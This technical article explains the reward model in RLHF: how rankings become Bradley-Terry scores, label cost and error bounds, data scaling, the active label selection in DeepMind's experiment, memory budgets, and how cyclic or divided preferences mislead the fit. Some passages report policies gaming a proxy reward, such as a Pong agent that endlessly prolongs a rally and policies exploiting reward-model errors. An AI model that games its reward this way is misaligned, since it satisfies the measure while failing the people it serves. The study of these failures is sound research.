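# The reward model as the weak stage of RLHF: label cost, misspecification and the problem of checking a learned reward

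## What does the reward model do in the three-stage pipeline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as the points in a video game. A summary or a piece of advice comes with no points, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. RLHF turns such preferences into numbers using a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.

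RLHF usually has three stages. A developer starts with a language model pretrained on a large body of text and usually trained further on instructions with good answers. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices, a step called reward inference. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt.

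Papers divide the pipeline differently, but the three cited here all put the reward model second. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, count pretraining, reward inference and policy training. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start later, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model trains on example answers that people wrote. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat pretraining as an optional step zero and the collection of feedback as the first stage.

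### From rankings to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made the InstructGPT models from its pretrained GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. The reward model stage used 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons, minus any ties, which the team dropped. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. The team replaced its last layer, which normally gives probabilities for the next word, with one that returns a single number.

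A ranking records which response a person preferred, but not by how much. Getting from there to a score takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, r(x, y) is the score of response y, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, because the difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, just as the difference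 between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives one response 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is σ(1.0), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so a developer can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt without changing the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

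Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters, θ, so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In practice the developer minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{w})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{l})\big)$$

N is the number of comparisons, xᵢ is the prompt in comparison i, the superscript w marks the response that the person preferred, l marks the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. If the person in the example preferred the response with the score of 2.0, the loss for that comparison is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person preferred the other response, to which the reward model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.27 in magnitude in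 the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the wrong prediction produces a correction nearly three times as large. Even a correct prediction widens the gap between the two scores slightly, until contrary labels offset the effect.

The details of fitting vary between papers. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each side, and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used in training. The contractors agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases.

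### Training the policy against the scores

In the third stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Each episode consisted of one customer prompt, one response and one score.

Maximising the score alone works badly. Casper and colleagues cite early experiments in which language models often ended up writing nonsense when nothing held them near their starting point. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away:

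$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The policy is π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began. 𝔼 is the average over prompts from the training distribution ρ and responses from the policy. The average logarithm of the ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. The number β sets the penalty's weight, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. With that weight, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy loses 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05 points of score.

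That is cheap, and the mathematics shows how cheap. Li and Yan give the policy that maximises the objective exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the formula for the optimal policy, the score is divided by β inside an exponent. If β is 0.02, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against another by e⁵, or about 148, whether that advantage reflects real quality or a reward model error. A finite training run may not reach this optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula and trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

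A reward model can also improve responses without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This needs no reinforcement learning, but it requires generating and scoring n responses for every prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also used reward-model scores to choose among versions of their supervised model. The scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

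### Why people do not supply the scores themselves

All of these uses require scores for text that no person has read. The third stage of InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. If a person took one minute to read and score each response, scoring one response per prompt would take about 517 hours, and the policy would have to wait for the scores before each update. For some tasks, a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic, or a language model can act as a judge. But when RLHF was being developed, the practical choice for open-ended tasks was between human judgement and a model trained to imitate it.

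Christiano and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Such policies could need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which made direct human reward, in their words, "prohibitively expensive". They instead showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. After 700 answers, the policies came close to policies trained on the true reward on eight robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour of human time, although nobody had written a reward function for a backflip. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 answers over 4 million frames of play, or roughly one per 3,000 frames, were enough to train a policy to keep level with other cars.

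The authors estimate that the method reduced interaction with people by roughly three orders of magnitude overall. But on Space Invaders and Breakout, it never matched training on the true score, even when a program used that score to supply faultless comparisons.

The same experiments show why RLHF uses comparisons rather than marks out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare consistently much more easily than they could give consistent absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the true total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely.

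Five years later, InstructGPT applied the idea to general instructions. Contractors preferred responses from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred its 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. These figures measure the whole pipeline, including supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for part of the gain. Ouyang and colleagues report a further improvement when they added training against the reward model.

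### What critics object to

The score that the policy earns in training is a proxy for the ground-truth reward, the score that would exactly express what people want. In an Atari game, the built-in score can serve as the ground truth, so Christiano and colleagues could see where the proxy differed from it. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The proxy had captured only part of the true reward. A general assistant has no built-in score that would expose such a gap.

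Casper and colleagues surveyed the known weaknesses of RLHF. Zhang and Ying used four of them to argue against reward inference, which their own algorithms do without.

Misspecification means the true process lies outside the set of models the developer is fitting, so more data of the same kind cannot remove the error. Casper and colleagues call the standard approach doubly misspecified because a reward function may be the wrong form for one person's values, and a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree.

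A second complaint is that reward models are hard to evaluate. Developers mostly use them where they have no true reward to check them against. They usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people about the results. This adds noise from the training run and relies on the same human approval that supplied the labels.

Distribution shift is another problem. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the developer used to fit the reward model, and their scores become less trustworthy. Gathering new comparisons from the changing policy helps, but the new data then depends on the reward model's earlier scores. The policy stops producing responses that the reward model underrates, so the new data no longer includes the examples needed to correct the mistake.

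The last of the four, overfitting, covers two problems. Zhang and Ying use the term for a problem that arises when the reward model and policy are trained jointly, and elsewhere for overfitting by the reward model. The passage in Casper and colleagues is about the policy. When developers run the stages one after another, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable, and the developers must decide how often to pay for fresh labels. Reward models also overfit. InstructGPT's reward model got worse when the team trained it on the same comparisons more than once.

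Of these four weaknesses, Casper and colleagues class only misspecification as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They think better technique could address the others. They also class a fifth weakness as fundamental, which is that a reward model can generalise wrongly even from correct labels. These classifications are judgements made in 2023, and experiments in this field do not always settle such questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes published results as "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings".

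Zhang and Ying also object that quite different reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons, especially a small set, and that some of these functions make it hard to train a good policy.

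## How many labels and how much computing does the reward stage need?

To label one comparison, a person may have to read two long responses, and the developer gets back a single binary answer that is sometimes wrong. Information theory gives a way to measure how little that is. Suppose that one of two responses is better, that nothing favours either in advance, and that people pick the better one 75% of the time. The information in one label, measured in bits, is then

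$$1 - H(0.75) = 1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19$$

H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty left after the label arrives. Settling which response is better takes one full bit, so this label removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty.

A developer can be more certain about one pair by asking more people to label it. If five people label it and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is about 90%. But the later labels partly repeat the earlier ones, so five labels on the same pair carry about 0.61 bits in total, compared with about 0.94 bits for one label on each of five different pairs. Voting also doesn't correct errors that raters share, such as being swayed by confident wording.

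The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had a right answer and the contractors erred independently, each would have been right about 84% of the time, and each label would carry 0.36 bits of information. Some of their disagreement probably came from wanting different things, and in those cases there was no single right answer.

A reward model must also estimate how much better one response is than another, which takes many more labels than finding out which is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. With 100 labels on one such pair, the standard error of the measured preference rate is more than four percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 1,875 labels. Collecting that many for every pair would be too expensive, so reward models pool evidence across pairs,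 assuming that responses with similar features deserve similar scores. The number of labels needed then depends on how many features there are and how well the comparisons cover them.

### An error bound for a fitted reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for the simplest case. They assume that the true reward is linear, so that the score of response y to prompt x is θ*·φ(x, y). The function φ turns the prompt and response into d numbers, the features, and θ* is the list of true weights. In a language model, φ would be the network without its last layer. Zhu and colleagues treat φ as known and fixed, and assume that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate from n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

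$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}\,n}+\lambda B^{2}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$$

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, C is a constant, and B is a limit on the length of θ*. The small positive number λ keeps the formula usable when the comparisons leave some features untested. The subscript on the left means that the error is √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)v), where v is the difference between the estimated and true weights.

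When λ is negligible, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed to keep the same bound.

The term γ depends on how large the scores can be. If L is a limit on the length of the feature list, γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), which is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of LB. γ is about 0.20 when LB is 1 and about 0.045 when LB is 3, where the same bound takes about 19 times as many comparisons. More comparisons are needed because nearly everyone picks the same response when the gap is wide, so another label adds little information about its size.

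The bound accounts for coverage through Σ, which measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature. For example, if a reward has two features, accuracy and politeness, and both responses in every pair are equally accurate, the comparisons can reveal the weight on politeness but not the weight on accuracy, because accuracy cancels out of every difference. The entry of Σ for accuracy is then zero, so with λ near zero the bound holds however wrong the accuracy weight is, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this.

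Zhu and colleagues prove that poor coverage can produce a bad policy even when the bound looks good. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, for every n greater than 1. This kind of failure happens because a rare response that wins its only comparison by mistake can get a very high estimated score, and more comparisons between other responses will not correct it.

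To fix this, they judge each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, which penalizes responses with little evidence behind them. The policy's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, if the comparisons cover the features of the best responses. They regard InstructGPT's KL penalty as a rough version of the same idea.

The constant C has no stated value, so developers can't calculate a labelling budget from the formula. They also retrain the features along with the last layer, which the theorem does not allow for. The main lesson for practice is the warning about coverage.

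### How large the datasets are, and who labelled them

InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, all with responses ranked by people, gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties, depending on how many responses were in each ranking. Pairs from the same ranking are not fully independent, because they share the same few texts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its chat models.

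Datasets have since grown to tens of millions of pairs, mostly without new human labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. About one million pairs came through the stage that involved human annotators, and language models labelled some of those, so people verified less than 4% of the training data.

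The procedure uses each human label in several ways. Annotators first check a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the human-checked ones. For each pair where the reward model errs or has low confidence, a search finds up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, and language models label these with human-checked examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, a second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. It keeps a pair if the reward model agrees with its existing label, and otherwise sends it to the language models for a decision.

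Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used human judgements that cost nothing to collect. Users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange vote answers up or down. The team paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. The voters were not comparing chatbot responses or following a labelling guide.

Such votes transfer quite well. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, StackExchange pairs scored higher than Reddit or Quora pairs on all five benchmark averages. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone predicted general human preferences about as well as pairs from the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%).

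Pretraining on votes helps most when paid labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, with and without this pretraining. On a test of judging code, pretraining added 8.6 percentage points with 7,000 fine-tuning pairs, 2.9 with 100,000, and 1.3 with 800,000. On a mathematics test, pretraining slightly lowered the score of the model fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs.

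### Does more data help?

"RLHF data" can mean either labelled examples for fitting the reward model or unlabelled prompts for training the policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported a plateau from adding prompts. The team collected more than 200,000 of them and trained policies against fixed reward models. The reward kept rising, while results on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then hardly moved. Later work has cited this plateau as evidence that more preference data brings little, although it concerns prompts rather than labels.

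In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues varied the reward model's training data and found that more data helped. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 sampled solutions each, and scored the reward model by best-of-n sampling. For a given dataset size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. However, the labels recorded whether each solution was correct, and such labels have little of the noise or disagreement found in human preferences. The experiment therefore cannot show that preference labels would behave the same way.

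Their other results suggest that adding computing elsewhere in the pipeline also brings limited gains. Sampling four responses per prompt in policy training was clearly better than sampling one, but going from 8 to 16 added little. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. On a test of general chat, the 9-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than the larger one. The team suspects the larger model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

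*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts in policy training rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

In the 2025 results, the benefit of more preference labels depends on what the developer measures and how carefully the labels were made. Wang and colleagues tracked the error of their reward models as the number of votes grew to 15 million. On tests with planted mistakes or irrelevant answers, the error fell steadily at every model size. On tests with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. On tests of subjective preference, extra data stopped helping early at all sizes and sometimes increased the error.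 The team suspects that what StackExchange voters reward conflicts with what the test labels favour, but did not confirm this.

Liu and colleagues found a similar limit with unchecked data. In an early 16-million-pair version of their dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. About 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

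They also tested how the information and tools given to annotators affect the value of their labels. They started from a model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, their labels raised it by 1.1 points. When they also had search engines and language models to check facts and run code, their labels raised it by 3.2 points.

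The three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain from the simplest form of labelling may be due to chance. The gain from the full protocol is well above that difference. In a related test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points, though the team could not afford to use the strongest models of the time at scale. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore get better results by spending more time on each label than by buying more labels, but the comparison does not include the cost of that extra time.

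### Choosing which pairs to compare

A developer can also get more from each label by choosing which pairs labelers compare. Zhu and colleagues point out that the coverage term in the error bound suggests one rule, which is to choose the pair whose difference in features the earlier comparisons cover least. This is a form of active learning, in which the algorithm selects its own training examples.

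Many online learning algorithms use optimism, meaning that they treat uncertain options as if they were good, and so try them. Li and Yan show that this can waste comparisons. For example, response A might have a reward of 1, and responses B and C rewards of 0. If the algorithm has never tried A, how B and C compare with A remains uncertain, so optimism makes the algorithm more likely to choose both B and C. It then draws both responses for the next comparison from its current policy, which usually means comparing B with C. The resulting label helps to rank B against C but provides no information about A.

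Li and Yan prove that under one published method, VPO, the policy can stay well below the best one for an exponentially long time. The probability is at least 16% that this lasts ½exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With r_max at 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is about 10²¹ rounds. They propose drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one, and prove that the total loss then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their guarantees are for a setting with no prompts and a fixed list of responses, which is much simpler than a language model's.

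### The DeepMind data-efficiency experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on a real language model at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts, each used for one comparison, and sent the comparisons for labelling in batches of 64. They compared four ways of collecting labels and training.

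Offline training runs the usual stages once, and the original policy generates all the responses for comparison. Every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, periodic training refits the reward model from its starting point on all the labels so far, trains a new policy from the original one, and uses that policy to generate the next responses.

Online training updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, and two of them, chosen at random, go to the rater. A small update fits the reward model to the new labels, and then another shifts the policy towards the responses that the updated reward model scores higher.

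Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, the team added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every response. Before the nudge, the signal is the predicted probability that the response beats its rival, minus one half, so a likely loser gets a negative signal. The paper shows that the nudge avoids the collapse without a lower learning rate.

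Information-directed training keeps the online procedure but chooses the pair deliberately. It adds an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model's main body, and each member gives its own estimate of the score. Each member combines a fixed random network with one that learns from the labels. Training makes the members' estimates more similar where labels are plentiful, but they still differ elsewhere. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by well under 5%.

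Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first response, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance. This may not be the pair with the most uncertain outcome. If all 100 members predict 50%, the outcome is a coin toss, but the variance is zero because the members agree that the responses are equally good. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the label will help show which half is wrong.

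One of the paper's example prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

The team measured each policy by its win rate against the original one on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed training did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training with 200,000. At one minute per label, that would save about 3,000 hours of human work. Previous studies of active selection had reported gains of two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts. The tenfold figure compares the complete method with offline training, so it includes the gains from training online as well as those from choosing pairs. Online training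 without a reward model was not competitive in their tests, which is relevant to whether the reward stage can be skipped.

A reward model, rather than people, labelled the responses during the experiment. DeepMind had built it on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human feedback. It scored both responses in a pair and chose one at random, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The random draws supplied some of the noise of human labelling, and all four methods used the same rater, so the comparison is fair. The team chose a rater much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be too complex for a 9-billion-parameter model to copy easily.

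Even so, the simulation was easier than the real problem because its choices followed exactly the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward models assumed. All the labels came from one rater with one fixed set of scores, whereas real raters disagree with each other and get tired. The active method also relies on its ensemble to distinguish missing knowledge from noise, which could be harder when people's choices don't follow the formula.

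Gemini's reward model, which served as the rater, also judged the final test. If a policy learned to score higher with that model in ways that people would not value, its win rate would still rise. The online methods also need each batch of 64 comparisons labelled before training can continue, so 20,000 labels from human raters would take about 313 successive rounds.

The paper's most quoted number has weaker support. It projects that one million labels with the new method would equal one billion with offline training, a gain of 1,000 times. To get this, the team fitted the curve

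$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's results, where w is the win rate, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve for the new method is steeper, so the projected gain keeps growing with n. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million imply that its exponent b is roughly 2.2 times that of offline training.

The offline data stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve 5,000-fold. The formula also requires both methods to approach a win rate of 100%. If the new method levelled off below that, the gain would shrink. If offline training levelled off first, it could never catch up, however many labels it used, and the ratio would be meaningless. The tenfold gain was measured in simulation, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about the shape of both curves far beyond the data.

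### Memory and computing

RLHF needs computing as well as labels. Hou and colleagues describe four networks involved in policy training with PPO: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a value model, also called a critic. The value model estimates how much reward a partly written response will earn, which steadies the updates.

A network in training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen network, which only produces outputs, takes about 2 bytes per parameter. With 8 billion parameters, a network therefore needs about 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen.

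| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reward model, reference policy | 288 GB |
| Critic-free methods | policy | reward model, reference policy | 160 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference policy | 144 GB |
| Critic-free, with the reward model updated online | policy, reward model | reference policy | 272 GB |

These totals exclude activations, the intermediate results a network stores while processing text, which can add a lot of memory for long responses. They also assume every network is in memory at once.

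By this count, the reward model takes up a small part of the memory PPO needs. The value model takes 128 GB and the frozen reward model 16 GB, so most of the memory DPO saves over PPO comes from having no value model. A developer can also drop the value model and keep the reward model, as in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. In tests by Hou and colleagues with four responses per prompt, PPO averaged 52.3 and GRPO 52.0 with a smaller reward model, and 53.5 and 53.6 with a larger one. GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and made its responses longer.

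Fitting the reward model once also takes little computing time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose there are 200,000 comparisons, each containing two texts of 500 tokens, counting the prompt. One training pass with an 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly seven hours on a single processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Labelling the same comparisons would take people about 3,300 hours at one minute each.

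Refitting the reward model from scratch each time new labels arrive takes far more computing than fitting it once. With m equal rounds, the first fit uses one share of the data, the second uses two, and the last uses m, so the total is (m + 1)/2 times the computing for a single fit to all the data. Eight rounds, about what the DeepMind team's periodic schedule needs for 200,000 labels, take 4.5 times as much. Refitting after each of the 3,125 batches would take more than 1,500 times as much, or over 10,000 processor-hours on the assumptions above. The developer would also have to retrain the policy every time, which takes longer still because the policy must generate new responses. Asghari and colleagues call frequent retraining "computationally onerous" and designed their small online updates to avoid it.

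Online training generates more text for each label than offline training. The DeepMind procedure generates 16 responses for each prompt that it sends to the rater, and another 16 for each prompt in a second batch that it uses only to update the policy. This comes to 32 responses per label, against four in the offline version. But the online method needs fewer labels. At 20,000 labels it has generated about 640,000 responses, while offline training with 200,000 labels has generated about 800,000. By these counts, the online method saves human labels without generating more text overall, although it must also train the policy and the reward model at the same time.

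## Do people choose the way the reward model assumes?

The error bound and most of the label counts in the previous section assume that people choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If they don't, the reward model is misspecified, and more labels won't correct it. More labels do reduce the errors caused by raters' mistakes or too few comparisons, which can occur even when the assumption holds. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) lists misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation as the three broad ways reward models fail.

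### What the formula takes for granted

Zhang and Ying trace the Bradley-Terry model to random utility models. In these models, a person picks the option with the higher utility, which is the sum of a part that is the same for everyone and private noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking one option is the logistic function of the difference between the shared parts. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different curve, the probit model, which dates from the 1920s.

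Applied to RLHF, this derivation assumes that each person has one stable score for each response, and that these scores are the same for everyone apart from the noise. It also assumes that choices depend only on the difference between two scores, and that raters can see whatever makes a response good or bad.

The reward model's assumption about the exact shape of the noise in people's choices does less damage when it fails than its other assumptions do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average utility if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response. That distribution can be normal, for example.

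Casper and colleagues argue that the reward model is misspecified in two ways, by assuming that scores are stable and that people share them. One person's preferences depend on context and change over time, but the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply across comparisons. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. That prediction would be wrong if they instead preferred C to A 70% of the time.

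No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each response as raters gave it. Here each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one response and 30% with the other, so if every pair is compared equally often, all three win half of their comparisons. Equal scores match those totals, and because the loss is convex in the scores, no other scores give a lower loss. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair.

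A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people are indifferent, although they have a clear preference in every pair. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the loss per comparison stays at log 2, or about 0.69, while a model that predicted the true rates would reach 0.61. Breaking the ties doesn't help much. Any strict order of the three responses contradicts the majority on at least one pair, so it agrees with at most 57% of choices, compared with 70% for a rule that picks the favourite in each pair separately.

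One person might prefer response A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for tone, which forms a cycle. A group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. If three equal subgroups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The label format can also hide a cycle, because InstructGPT's contractors ranked whole sets of responses and a single ranking cannot contain a cycle.

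### Raters who want different things

Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. These rates alone can't distinguish mistakes from real disagreement, and the standard loss treats both as noise. Agreement of 73%, about the InstructGPT rate, could mean that raters want the same thing but each makes a mistake on 16% of pairs. It could also mean that, on every pair, 84% of raters consistently prefer one response and 16% consistently prefer the other. Asking the same raters again would distinguish these cases, because raters who make random mistakes would contradict themselves about 27% of the time, while raters with consistent preferences never would.

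Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each rater is perfectly consistent, and the developer collects equal numbers of labels on each pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 0.31, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.24.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
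| B and C | 100% | 82% |

Although 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reward model ranks B higher, again because the fit matches total wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the alternatives, given unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. If A has a higher fitted score than B, the model predicts that A wins more often than B against any common rival, and that A beats B more often than not. A's predicted total wins are therefore higher, and at the best fit the predicted totals equal the real ones.

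A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and collective decisions, notes that the Borda count can fail to select a Condorcet winner. A committee might reasonably choose B over A anyway, because 40% of raters rank A last and none rank B last.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on which pairs the developer happens to label. A would win if C were left out, or if C were included but raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The policy would then learn to give a different response, even though no rater's opinion had changed. Active selection, which saved labels in the DeepMind experiment, changes the mix of pairs by design. That experiment could not reveal the problem because its simulated rater had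 a single fixed set of scores.

The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig (2024), who point out a limit on the comparison with elections. An election has a short list of candidates, but a language model can write a vast number of related responses, and the model changes as the labels come in. The Borda result therefore describes the direction in which the standard loss pushes a reward model, which need not match the result exactly.

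### What comparisons leave out

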